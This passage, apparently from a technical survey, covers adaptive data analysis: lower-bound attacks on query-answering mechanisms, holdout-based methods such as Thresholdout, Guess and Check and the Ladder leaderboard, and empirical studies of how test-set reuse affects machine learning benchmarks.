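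Encryption does not extend the attack to mechanisms that are not natural, because changing a query's value outside the sample also changes the encrypted text, which a deterministic mechanism could use in place of random bits. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each population point at one of M places, chosen at random. The query has the intended values at the hidden places and random values everywhere else. When the threshold moves past a point, the analyst also redraws the random values so that, almost certainly, every sample without that point still gives an answer on the same side of 1/2. This works because M is vastly larger than the number of possible samples, so the answers can depend only slightly on the value at a typical place. The records need about n²·log n bits. In July 2026 the researchers could prove the result only under extra assumptions or for an even larger set of possible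 data points. They obtained the present proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6).

A limited supply of random bits helps only a little. If the mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst keeps a list of all combinations of a sample and a setting of the bits, which starts out 2^b times as long as the list without random bits. The limit on the number of queries becomes order n·log n + b. Each random bit allows at most about 6.6 more queries, so answering about n² queries requires about n² random bits, up to logarithmic factors, and that many are also enough.

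This attack must be tailored to the mechanism's program, whereas the attacks of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman use the same analyst against every mechanism. A randomised mechanism is a random choice among deterministic ones, so a single analyst that defeated all deterministic mechanisms after n·log n queries would also defeat Gaussian noise. That is impossible, because Gaussian noise can answer about n² queries.

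Real analysts cannot carry out the attack, because even for a sample of 10 points the initial list has 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, entries. Cohen and colleagues confirm an old observation that an efficient deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries from analysts with limited computing power. The mechanism extracts a few random bits from the sample and expands them with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. In practice, software that generates its noise from a short secret seed is therefore adequate if the generator is cryptographically secure.

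The following table compares the attacks, leaving out constants and, except in the last row, logarithms.

| Attack | Mechanisms defeated | Queries | Bits per record | Analyst knows the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Ullman | Efficient | n³ | Far fewer than n | Yes |
| Steinke and Ullman, encryption | Efficient | n² | Far fewer than n | Yes |
| Steinke and Ullman, one-time pad | All | n² | n² | Yes |
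| Elder | Those that answer with posterior means | n⁴ | n⁴ | No |
| Nissim and colleagues | Efficient | n² | Far fewer than n | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Deterministic | n·log n | n²·log n | Yes |

### Populations close to a known distribution

The encrypted populations occupy a tiny share of the possible data points, and the mechanism can't find which ones. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, shows that a mechanism can be fast without needing much data if the population is more spread out. Suppose the mechanism can draw unlimited points from a known distribution G, called the prior. The population P is λ-dense relative to G if P(x) ≤ G(x)/λ for every x. For λ = 1/2, no data point is more than twice as likely under P as under G.

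A filtered population is dense. If G describes all residents of a country and an unknown rule determines who answers a survey, the respondents are λ-dense as long as at least a share λ of residents respond. Labelled data are another example. Suppose the features x come from a known distribution and an unknown function f assigns one of two labels. Let the prior G draw x from the same distribution and choose the label by a fair coin flip. Each pair (x, f(x)) then has twice the probability under P that it has under G, so λ is 1/2 however complicated f is.

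Huh's mechanism resembles private multiplicative weights, but it doesn't have to list the possible data points. Let w(x) = P(x)/G(x), so that the population answer q(P) is the average of w(x)·q(x) over G. The mechanism keeps an estimate v of w and answers q with the average of v(x)·q(x) over G. If this is too far from the empirical answer, the mechanism adds a small multiple of q to v or subtracts one. So v is always a short weighted sum of earlier queries, and the average of v(x)·q(x) for a new query q is a weighted sum of averages of products of two queries, which the mechanism can estimate by drawing points from G.

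Ignoring sampling errors, we can see why few updates are needed by following the average of (w − v)² over G. v is 0 at the start, so this is initially the average of w², which is at most 1/λ because w has mean 1 and never exceeds 1/λ. If the reply is too low by more than α and the mechanism adds ηq to v, the average falls by more than 2ηα − η², because Huh's queries take the values +1 and −1. With η = α, each update lowers the average by more than α², so there can be at most 1/(λα²) updates.

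The rest of the proof is a union bound over the possible lists of updates, as for private multiplicative weights without noise. It gives

n of order log(k/α)/(λα⁴) + log(1/β)/α².

Huh's mechanism has 1/λ where private multiplicative weights without noise has log|X|. Its running time is polynomial in k, 1/α, 1/λ and the number of bits per record. It is also accurate for adaptive queries, unlike Hardt and Rothblum's shortcut for spread-out populations.

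The result is consistent with the computational limit. The population in Steinke and Ullman's attack is uniform over 2000n of the 2^d possible records, so 1/λ is 2^d/(2000n) relative to a uniform prior, and Huh's formula gives an astronomical sample size. In practice, a good prior is hard to find. The distribution of the features may be known exactly in a simulation or a designed experiment, but nobody has an exact sampler for photographs or medical records. The sample size also grows steeply with 1/α⁴. For λ = 1/2 and α = 0.1, the factor 1/(λα⁴) is 20,000 before the logarithm and the constant are included.

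Huh's mechanism adds no noise and is not differentially private. It still limits the risk that someone uses the transcript to find a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset, provided the number of possible update lists grows only polynomially with n.

### Queries that overlap

Other mechanisms use relationships between the queries and make no assumption about the population. Suppose an attribute has 2²⁰ possible values, and the analyst asks how many people are at or below each value. With independent noise, one person can affect all 2²⁰ counts, so the noise in each must be proportional to √(2²⁰) = 1,024. The mechanism can instead count people in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ neighbouring values, and add noise only to the block counts. Each person is in 21 blocks, and each answer is a sum of at most 20 block counts, so the noise in an answer is proportional to at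 most √21·√20, or about 20.

In general, the queries form a matrix Q with one row per query and one column per possible data point, which can be factored as Q = LR. In the example, the rows of R are the blocks, and L describes how to combine them. The mechanism adds noise to the answers to R and multiplies the result by L. Its error is proportional to the length of the longest row of L times the length of the longest column of R. The smallest such product over all factorisations is called γ₂(Q). An earlier result shows that when all queries are known in advance and the dataset is large enough, no differentially private mechanism has an error of lower order than γ₂(Q).

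Aleksandar Nikolov, Haohua Tang and Jonathan Ullman showed that a mechanism can build a nearly optimal factorisation as queries arrive one at a time, but their accuracy guarantee fails for adaptive queries. Many answers share the same noise, so an analyst can overfit to it by learning about it from earlier answers and then choosing a query on which the errors add up.

Nikolov and Tang (2026) solved the problem in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* by combining the factorisation with a public estimate that the mechanism corrects only when necessary. Let h be the vector of the number of times each possible data point occurs in the dataset.

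1. When a query arrives, the mechanism extends R if necessary and expresses the query as a combination of the rows of R.
2. It answers from a public estimate of Rh, after a private test of whether this answer is accurate enough.
3. If the test fails, it releases a fresh noisy answer and corrects the estimate in the direction of the query.
4. It then moves this direction to a separate layer with its own estimate, so that later corrections in the original layer cannot undo the repair.

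As in the sparse vector technique, passed tests use almost none of the privacy budget. The dimensions of the layers shrink geometrically, so there are only logarithmically many layers. With high probability, every count is accurate on the dataset to within γ₂(Q) times a power of log|X|, even when the queries are chosen adaptively.

For large datasets, this settles a question that Mark Bun, Thomas Steinke and Ullman raised. Adaptive queries require at most an extra factor of a power of log|X| compared with the same queries submitted all at once. Part of this factor is unavoidable, since Nikolov and Tang prove that some sequences require an extra factor of about √(log|X|)/log log|X| even if the analyst fixes them in advance but reveals them one by one.

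The transfer theorem extends the accuracy to the population. The gain is large for thresholds, ranges and repeated questions, but small for unrelated random queries such as those in a fingerprinting attack. Like private multiplicative weights, the method uses vectors with one entry per possible data point, so it suits data with few attributes.

### Correlated data

All these results assume independent data points. Without independence, even a single query can be impossible to answer. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, give the example of a source that produces, with equal probability, either n copies of 1/2 or n copies of a fixed number that is 0 or 1. If the sample is all 1/2, the expected mean could be 1/4 or 3/4, and the data don't show which.

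Bassily and Freund therefore restricted the analyst to concentrated queries, whose empirical answer on a fresh sample is within some τ of the population answer except with a small probability ν. By definition, exact empirical answers to fixed queries are accurate under this restriction. But the known efficient mechanisms could answer only about n adaptive queries, even when τ and ν were as small as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for independent data.

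Rapoport and colleagues prove that no mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution can do better. In their construction, a sample has only 1/τ distinct points, each from a different part of X and repeated τn times. A query that is nonzero in only one part has an empirical answer between 0 and τ, so it is always concentrated. The analyst can still identify the repeated points one part at a time, by scoring candidates much as in the fingerprinting attack. Such noise fails after about min{1/ν, 1/τ²} queries, up to logarithmic factors. With τ = 1/√n and a much smaller ν, this is about n queries, compared with n² for independent data.

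They also give a simple proof that noise reaches this limit, by comparing the mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population answers. As long as every query stays concentrated on the sample, the two sets of answers differ by at most τ before the noise is added. Noise small enough to keep the answers accurate can hide a shift of τ in about 1/τ² answers, because the privacy loss grows with the square root of their number. Answering more queries on correlated data would require either a mechanism that does something other than add independent noise, or data with more structure than concentration alone provides.

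## Checking answers against a holdout instead of perturbing them all

Independent noise protects every answer, including the many that would have been accurate without it. If most queries do no harm, a mechanism can protect only the answers to the few that do. It gets a guess at each answer from another source, checks the guess against a holdout set, and reveals something new about the holdout only when the check fails. Such mechanisms rely on the sparse vector technique or on a count of possible transcripts, so the amount of data they need depends mainly on the number of failed checks. They are also fast, because they don't have to list all possible data points. This is consistent with the limit of about n² queries for efficient mechanisms, because a hostile analyst can make the checks fail until the mechanism stops answering.

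### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for the usual division of data into a training set and a holdout set. The analyst can use the whole training set in any way, but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents the method in the journal Science.

The user first sets a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget of B failures. Thresholdout then works as follows:

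1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each query, compute its mean on the training set and its mean on the holdout.
3. Compare the difference between the two means with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold.
4. If the difference is within the threshold, return the training mean.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout mean plus Laplace noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
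6. Once the budget is zero, refuse all further queries.

The analyst can compute the training mean without the holdout, so a passed check reveals only that the two means are close. The privacy proof treats the training set as part of the query, and its guarantee covers only the n holdout points. By simple composition, the whole interaction is (2B/(σn), 0)-differentially private, however many checks pass.

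To guarantee an error of at most α on k queries, Dwork and colleagues set T = 3α/4 and σ = α/(96·ln(4k/β)). With high probability, the noise then shifts the threshold by at most α/8, and the holdout mean of every query lies within α/8 of the population answer. A training mean that passes the check is therefore off by at most 3α/4 + α/8 + α/8 = α. Conversely, if a check fails, the training mean was off by at least 3α/4 − α/8 − α/8 = α/2, so harmless queries do not use up the budget. The holdout must have a size of order

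ln(k/β)/α² · min{ B, √(B·ln(ln(k/β)/α)) }.

The first factor would be needed even if the k queries were fixed in advance. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number of failures stays somewhat below n². *The Generic Holdout*, which proposes an alternative, states that the reusable holdout allows only quadratically many queries. That is true when every query overfits the training set, but not when the analyst rarely overfits.

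Thresholdout's published settings have large constants. For 10,000 queries, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, they require about 2.1 million holdout points for each failure in the budget, while Gaussian noise can answer all 10,000 with 920,000 points. For a million queries, Thresholdout needs 2.8 million points per failure and Gaussian noise needs about 10 million in total, so Thresholdout needs less data only if the budget is three failures or fewer. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use.

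The user has to choose k as well as T, σ and B, because σ depends on k. Choosing B is hardest, because it requires forecasting how often the analyst will overfit. If only training values that look too good matter, a one-sided check saves budget by ignoring errors in the other direction. The proof holds for guesses from any source, not only a training set.

### The experiment with 10,000 attributes

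Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data, with 10,000 points each in the training and holdout sets and 10,000 attributes per point. Every attribute was normally distributed noise and every label was a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and a size of at least 0.01 on each. For pure noise, 0.01 is one standard deviation of the correlation on either set. The analyst then built a classifier from the k remaining attributes with the largest training correlations, using only the signs of the correlations.

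With a standard holdout, the classifier built from 500 attributes averaged more than 63% on both the training set and the holdout across 100 runs, even though the holdout had to confirm every attribute.

A short calculation gives the same figure. About 5% of the noise attributes, or 500 of the 10,000, pass both tests by chance, and their average holdout correlation is about 0.015. Over 500 attributes, the classifier's sum has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 22.4, so it has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.34), or 63%. The analyst had already used the holdout to select the attributes, so it could no longer give an unbiased score. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would fail in the same way if the analyst used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the result.

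The runs with Thresholdout used a threshold of 0.04, a noise parameter of 0.01, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. A noise attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so the check usually passes and the analyst learns little about the holdout. If every check passed, the 500 attributes with the largest training correlations would give a training accuracy of about 70% and a holdout accuracy of about 50%. That gap is five times the threshold, so the final check fails and Thresholdout returns a value near 50%. A classifier with few attributes can have a training accuracy within 4 points of its holdout accuracy. Thresholdout then returns the training accuracy, so its reports were off by up to 4 points, although the classifiers hardly overfitted the holdout.

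A second experiment included real signal, because a mechanism that hid everything would also prevent overfitting. Dwork and colleagues shifted the mean of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label. The best possible classifier for these data has an accuracy of Φ(0.06·√20), about 61%. The 20 real correlations are about six standard deviations from zero and appear in both the training and holdout sets. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its accuracy on fresh data was close to the reported accuracy.

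The proof does not cover these runs. With Laplace noise of scale 0.01 and 10,000 holdout points, each failure would add 0.02 to ε, so dozens of failures would make ε too large for the transfer theorem. The experiment therefore shows how Thresholdout behaves with one plausible analyst, but does not establish a guarantee for all analysts.

SparseValidate, from the same researchers, accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether an algorithm picks the same variables there as on the training set. The user limits both the total number of questions and the number of failed validations, and the mechanism stops when either limit is reached. It adds no noise. With at most B failures among k questions, there are at most about k^B possible transcripts, few enough for a union bound to suffice. For checks of a mean with tolerance α, B can be as large as α²n/ln(k). With 10,000 points,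 10,000 questions and a tolerance of 0.05, this allows only two failures. When a check fails, SparseValidate doesn't provide a corrected value.

### EffectiveRounds

Thresholdout never replaces its training set. Once an analyst has badly overfitted to that set, many queries in a row may fail the holdout check and use up the budget. EffectiveRounds, from Dwork and colleagues' first paper, discards the overfitted data and continues with a fresh sample.

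It is meant for analysts who ask many questions but rarely stop to look at the answers. Queries have r rounds of adaptivity if they fall into r + 1 batches, and each batch depends only on answers to earlier batches. The majority-vote attack has one such round, between the questions about single features and the final vote. An analyst who knew where the rounds lay could use a fresh sample for each batch. EffectiveRounds achieves the same growth rate without this knowledge:

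1. Divide the data into r estimation samples and one larger detection sample.
2. Answer each query with its exact mean on the current estimation sample.
3. Before releasing the answer, compare it with the detection sample through the sparse vector technique, using a threshold of α/4.
4. If they disagree, return a noisy answer from the detection sample instead, discard the estimation sample and move to the next one.
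5. Stop after r failures.

Queries within a batch can be treated as if they were chosen before the fresh estimation sample was drawn, so their exact means on that sample are accurate. A failure is likely only after the analyst has used earlier answers to choose new queries. The total sample size is of order r·log(k)/α².

In the majority-vote attack, the answers about single features pass the check. With 10,000 features and an estimation sample of 5,900 points, the final vote would score about 85% on the estimation sample but about 50% on the detection sample. The mechanism therefore returns a value near 50% and replaces the estimation sample. The attack causes one failure, no matter how many features it uses.

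A round of adaptivity that does not cause overfitting does not count towards r, so an analyst who looks at every answer but mostly asks sensible questions may need only a small r. But the user must choose r in advance, along with α and the failure probability for each query, and the mechanism halts if r is too low.

Detecting the rounds takes far more data than answering the queries. The published sizes are 4·ln(12/β)/α² for each estimation sample and 1,152·r·ln(12/β)/α² for the detection sample, where α is the error, β is the failure probability for one query and r is the number of rounds. For 10,000 queries with an error of 0.1 and β = 5 × 10⁻⁶, each estimation sample needs about 5,900 points, and the detection sample needs 1.7 million for each round. Approximate differential privacy, with δ above zero, would let the detection sample grow more slowly with r, but the total size of the estimation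 samples would still grow in proportion to r in the worst case.

### Guess and Check

Both Thresholdout and EffectiveRounds promise the same error for every answer and need a limit on failures from the start. Guess and Check, by Rogers and colleagues, attaches an interval to each answer and has no such limit. It divides the data at random into a guess set and a holdout. Any method at all may use the guess set to propose an answer a and a half-width w, with the claim that the population answer lies within w of a. For each query the mechanism then does the following:

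1. Compute the empirical answer on the holdout, and a tolerance t within which this answer is reliable.
2. If the guess and the holdout answer differ by at most w − t, release the guess with its interval.
3. Otherwise count a failure, and return the holdout answer rounded just finely enough for an interval of half-width w around it to be valid.
4. If no amount of rounding makes that interval valid, return an empty answer and stop.

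The guess needs no separate proof because the check validates it. A user can therefore add much less noise than the worst-case theory requires and still give a valid interval whenever the guess passes.

Each failure makes later checks stricter. Someone who has the guess set, but not the holdout, can reconstruct the transcript from the positions of the failures and the rounded answers released there. Before query i, with f failures so far, the number of possible transcripts is at most

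N = C(i − 1, f) · (1/γ₁) · … · (1/γ_f),

where C(i − 1, f) is the number of ways to place the failures and γ_j is the step to which the mechanism rounded the j-th released answer. The mechanism allows query i a failure probability of β·c_{i−1}·c_f/N, with c_j = 6/(π²(j + 1)²). These constants add up to 1, so the mechanism can divide β among an unlimited number of queries and failures.

Suppose the holdout has 10,000 points, β is 0.05 and each failure releases an answer rounded to a multiple of 0.05. At query 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 0.034 with no failures, 0.060 after four and 0.107 after twenty. If every guessed interval has a half-width of 0.1, no further guess can pass after twenty failures, and the mechanism stops. To continue, a user can widen the guessed intervals after each failure, but they may eventually become too wide to be useful.

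Rogers and colleagues tested Guess and Check with up to 40,000 queries. Most were random and fixed in advance, but each query whose position in the sequence was a perfect square combined earlier queries to overfit. With about 2,000 or more data points, Guess and Check answered more queries than either sample splitting or rounded empirical answers. With guesses from the Gaussian mechanism, it certified roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best proof did for Gaussian noise alone. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.005 made hardly any difference.

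Guesses from Thresholdout did better still, allowing close to a hundred times as many certified answers as Gaussian guesses with 8,000 or more points. A tolerance that adapts to the query's variance also helped. For queries with a population answer of 0.9, it increased the number of answers almost a hundredfold on the larger datasets.

In a run with 30,000 points, the first interval had a half-width of 0.06. Each failed check widened the next guess by 40%, up to a limit of 0.17. Four checks failed in 40,000 queries. The certified half-width was almost always less than twice the largest actual error, which the analyst cannot see.

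These results are favourable in one respect, because Rogers and colleagues tuned each mechanism to this particular sequence of queries. A user who doesn't know what the analyst will ask has to choose the split, the guessing method and the initial half-widths without such tuning. A poor choice causes more failures, but the intervals remain valid.

In the same paper, the worst error that an attack achieved came close to the proven bound for the Gaussian mechanism, but for Thresholdout the gap was large and grew with the number of queries. Rogers and colleagues adapted their strongest query to Thresholdout and tried attacks based on fingerprinting codes, with similar results. Either Thresholdout is much safer than anyone has proved, or the best attack is still unknown. Guess and Check avoids the question by testing Thresholdout's answers on data that Thresholdout has not used.

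### Leaderboards

The organiser of a machine learning competition can ask for less. A leaderboard shows the best score of each team, so the scores of all its weaker submissions do not have to be accurate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. Let L(f) be the population loss of a classifier f, for example its share of wrong predictions, and let R_t be the score on the board after submission t. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as

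max over t of | min{L(f₁), …, L(f_t)} − R_t |.

The Ladder mechanism uses the previous best score as its guess. It computes the empirical loss of a new submission and, if the loss is lower than that score by more than a step size η, publishes the loss rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the team learns only that the submission did not improve on that score by more than η.

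A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. The rounds and values of these improvements determine the whole transcript, so there are few enough possible transcripts for a union bound. With η of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), the leaderboard error is of the same order. For 10,000 submissions and 10,000 test labels, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.17 with 95% confidence at the best η (about 0.055). With 100,000 labels, the error is at most 0.08. The bound for Gaussian noise in that case is 0.305, but it covers all 10,000 scores, not just the best one.

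The Ladder has no budget that can run out. The organiser chooses η and need not limit the number of submissions in advance, though the error bound grows slowly as that number increases. Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free version, which publishes a score only if it is a statistically significant improvement. Under their majority-vote attack, this version showed only a small bias, whereas Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate. On files from a real Kaggle competition, the parameter-free version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

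To rank several teams, the organiser can run one Ladder for each team, but a participant with many accounts then gets many Ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts, an error of α requires a sample of order M/α³, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each rank on the board, which does not depend on who made a submission.

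No leaderboard can have an error of lower order than √(log(k)/n), even for classifiers fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between this bound and the Ladder's error with a randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, which adds Laplace noise to both the comparison and the published score. Its error is of order n^(−0.4), up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about half the Ladder's error at n = 10,000.

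The exponent comes from balancing the error due to noise and step size against overfitting. If each update has privacy parameter ε, the noise and the step are of order 1/(εn), so there can be about εn updates. By advanced composition, the overfitting can then be of order ε·√(εn). The two errors are equal when ε is n^(−3/5), which makes both n^(−2/5).

Hardt also shows why further progress is difficult. An analyst can use any accurate leaderboard to answer ordinary statistical queries:

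1. Turn the query into a series of artificial classifiers, each with a loss α/2 lower than the one before.
2. Submit them in order until the score on the board changes.
3. Calculate the answer to the query from the new score.

Each query lowers the best score by at most 3α/2, so a leaderboard with an error of α/2 yields about 1/(3α) answers with an error of α. A better leaderboard would therefore also be a better mechanism for adaptive queries, at least when there are few of them.

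The same reduction explains a weakness of the original Ladder, whose published scores stay close to the empirical ones. Hardt calls such mechanisms faithful. An attacker can extract about 1/α nearly exact answers and combine them as in the majority vote, which overfits by order √(1/(αn)). This exceeds α unless α is at least of order n^(−1/3), and Hardt proves that no faithful mechanism can achieve a smaller order of error. A practical version of the attack heavily biased the Ladder but was ineffective against the Shaky Ladder.

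The Shaky Ladder requires the organiser to fix the number of submissions and the failure probability in advance. Its published settings are designed for the proof rather than for practical use. With 10,000 labels, 10,000 submissions and β = 0.05, the required improvement in loss is about 0.56. The leaderboard starts at a loss of 1, so a first submission with 50% accuracy would normally leave it unchanged.

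### Counting rounds of adaptivity in a program

If the analyst is a program, software can estimate its adaptivity before the program runs on any data. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called AdaptFun. Adaptivity here is the number of successive batches of queries, so queries fixed in advance count as one batch and the majority-vote attack counts as two.

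AdaptFun reads a program written in a small language with a special command for queries. It builds a graph in which an arrow connects two variables if one can influence the other, either through its value or by deciding which branch of the program runs. For each variable, it calculates an upper limit on how often the program can assign it. It estimates adaptivity as the largest number of queries on any path through the graph that respects these limits. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is never too low.

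AdaptFun's estimate of the number of rounds can be too high. One test program takes a certain branch only on every second pass through a loop. AdaptFun does not detect this, so it reports about 2k rounds when the true number is k + 1. The estimate was tight on most of the 25 test programs. AdaptFun analysed a 502-line program in little more than a second, but it took about 85 minutes on a 46-line one and was too slow to finish on three programs with deeply nested loops. A coarser version of the tool handled those three almost instantly.

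The tool then recommends a mechanism by comparing √k with r·√(log k), where k is the estimated number of queries and r the number of rounds. It recommends sample splitting if √k is much larger, Gaussian noise if √k is much smaller, and Thresholdout if the two are similar. The known sample sizes suggest comparing √k with r·log(k) instead, since Gaussian noise needs on the order of √k/α² points and EffectiveRounds needs on the order of r·log(k)/α². Liu and colleagues call their rule a rough heuristic because it ignores all constants.

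They measured root-mean-square errors for 17 programs on synthetic data, setting the programs' size parameters first to 10 and then to 1,000. The table shows some of the results for 1,000. Errors can exceed 1 because some programs query quantities with a wider range than 0 to 1.

| Program | No mechanism | Splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round classifier | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 | Splitting |
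| Logistic regression by gradient descent | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 | Gaussian noise |
| Decision tree | 1.465 | 1.283 | 1.379 | 1.414 | Gaussian noise |
| Search for the best of many options | 2.045 | 1.396 | 3.415 | 1.287 | Thresholdout |

At this size, the rule's choice had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of the 17 programs. The right choice depends on size as well as structure. For logistic regression with the parameters set to 10, Thresholdout had an error of 0.06 and Gaussian noise 0.10, whereas in the table Gaussian noise had the lower error.

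The rule can also increase the error. For a program that repeats queries, with the parameters set to 10, it selected Gaussian noise, which raised the error from 0.75 without any mechanism to 6.01. Using no mechanism gave the smallest error for that program, but the rule does not include that option.

AdaptFun users don't have to guess a budget of failures, but they must write the whole analysis as a program and choose its size parameters before it starts. If the recommended mechanism is Thresholdout, Thresholdout's own budget still applies. When an analyst decides what to ask only after seeing each answer, there is no program to analyse, so AdaptFun has to treat every query as the start of a new round. Guess and Check can measure the harm as it happens in this case.

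## How much overfitting test-set reuse causes in machine learning

A hostile analyst can overfit badly to any test set that returns exact scores, but most machine learning developers are trying to build better models. Several groups have measured how much overfitting ordinary development causes, and most found little. The exceptions involve small test sets, detailed feedback, and programs that search hard for a high score.

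A benchmark score can overstate a model's real performance for three reasons. First, developers may have used earlier scores on the same test set to choose the model, which is adaptive reuse. Second, the training data may have included the test data. *Line Goes Up? (2025)* cites many studies that found evidence of this in language models. Third, the data the model is used on in practice may come from a different distribution than the test data.

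Noisy answers and proxy distributions address only adaptive reuse. They cannot help if a model has memorised the test questions or if the population has changed. However, they all require the test data to stay secret, which also keeps the data out of training sets.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions make it possible to measure the effect of adaptive reuse separately. The organiser normally splits the test set at random into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores appear only at the end and decide the winner. Both parts come from the same distribution and participants cannot adapt to the private part, so any difference between a submission's public and private scores is due to adaptive overfitting or chance. In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared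 these scores for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. If participants had overfitted heavily, public accuracy would have kept rising after private accuracy stopped improving. In all but one competition, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. The results were more mixed among the top 10% of submissions, but in the four most popular competitions public and private accuracy still differed by only about one percentage point.

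One of these four, a speech recognition challenge, received 24,263 submissions against a public set of 3,171 examples. If the labels were coin flips between two classes, an attacker who combined that many queries by majority vote would score about 99% on the public set with a true accuracy of 50%. The best tenth of the challenge's submissions did slightly better on the private set than on the public one. In another of the four, where accuracies were around 55%, public scores were too high by about one point.

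Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the differences. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In most of the popular competitions, improbable gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as would be expected from adaptive overfitting. However, the calculation assumes a separate random division for every submission, whereas real submissions share one division and often resemble one another. With almost 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The test suggests some overfitting, but the effect is small.

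In five of the 34 competitions, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by more than two points on average. Roelofs and colleagues found a flaw in the data of each:

- In the worst case, the public and private parts did not come from the same distribution.
- In another, about 4,000 test examples came from only seven people.
- The other three had a public set of 90 examples, or private sets of 209 and 100.

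With 90 examples, the standard error of an accuracy score can exceed five percentage points. A very small test set also makes it easier to work out which examples are public. The gaps shrank among the very best submissions in these competitions, so Roelofs and colleagues do not count the gaps as adaptive overfitting. They suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

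In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost ten years. They used the original image sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

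To find the cause, they divided the drop for each model into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − old population accuracy) + (old population accuracy − new population accuracy) + (new population accuracy − new score).

The drop in accuracy can be split into adaptive overfitting, the change of distribution, and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence.

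No experiment can separate the first two parts for a single model, but comparing many models gives some evidence. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so under adaptive overfitting their advantage over earlier models should shrink on new data, but it grew. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a rise from 90% to 95% on the old test set corresponded to a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new one. On ImageNet, the factor was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

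A change of distribution could easily have caused drops of this size. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often human labellers agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original procedure, but rose by 2.1 points on the version with the clearest images.

The replication could not rule out a form of adaptive overfitting in which reuse inflates every model's score by the same amount, because the order and the slope would look the same. The Kaggle study partly addresses this problem because its public and private sets mostly share a distribution. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that benchmarks produce reliable rankings but not reliable accuracies. His example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet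 in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking stayed the same.

### Tuning on the test set

Developers sometimes tune directly on the data they use to report results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) list well-known image and language models whose published code or papers show this, often because the official test labels are secret. To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models. They drew 30 random splits of the data for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, and trained 30 random configurations on each split. They picked the best configuration once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and measured the inflation as the difference between the two picks' test scores.

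| Benchmark | Classes | Mean inflation, by architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | None |
| RTE | 2 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | None |
| MRPC | 2 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | One neighbouring pair |
| CoLA | 2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | One neighbouring pair |

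The last column compares how the architectures rank when all are tuned on the test set with how they rank when all are tuned on validation data. When only one competitor tuned on the test set, which makes the comparison unfair, 18 of the 40 entries overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues also mention one model that was deliberately tuned on the test set and reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards.

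Random search is a very mild form of reuse because it fixes all 30 configurations before using any score, so only the final choice depends on the test set. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of configurations, as it does for queries fixed in advance. Fregonara and colleagues say methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

### Best-of-many submissions

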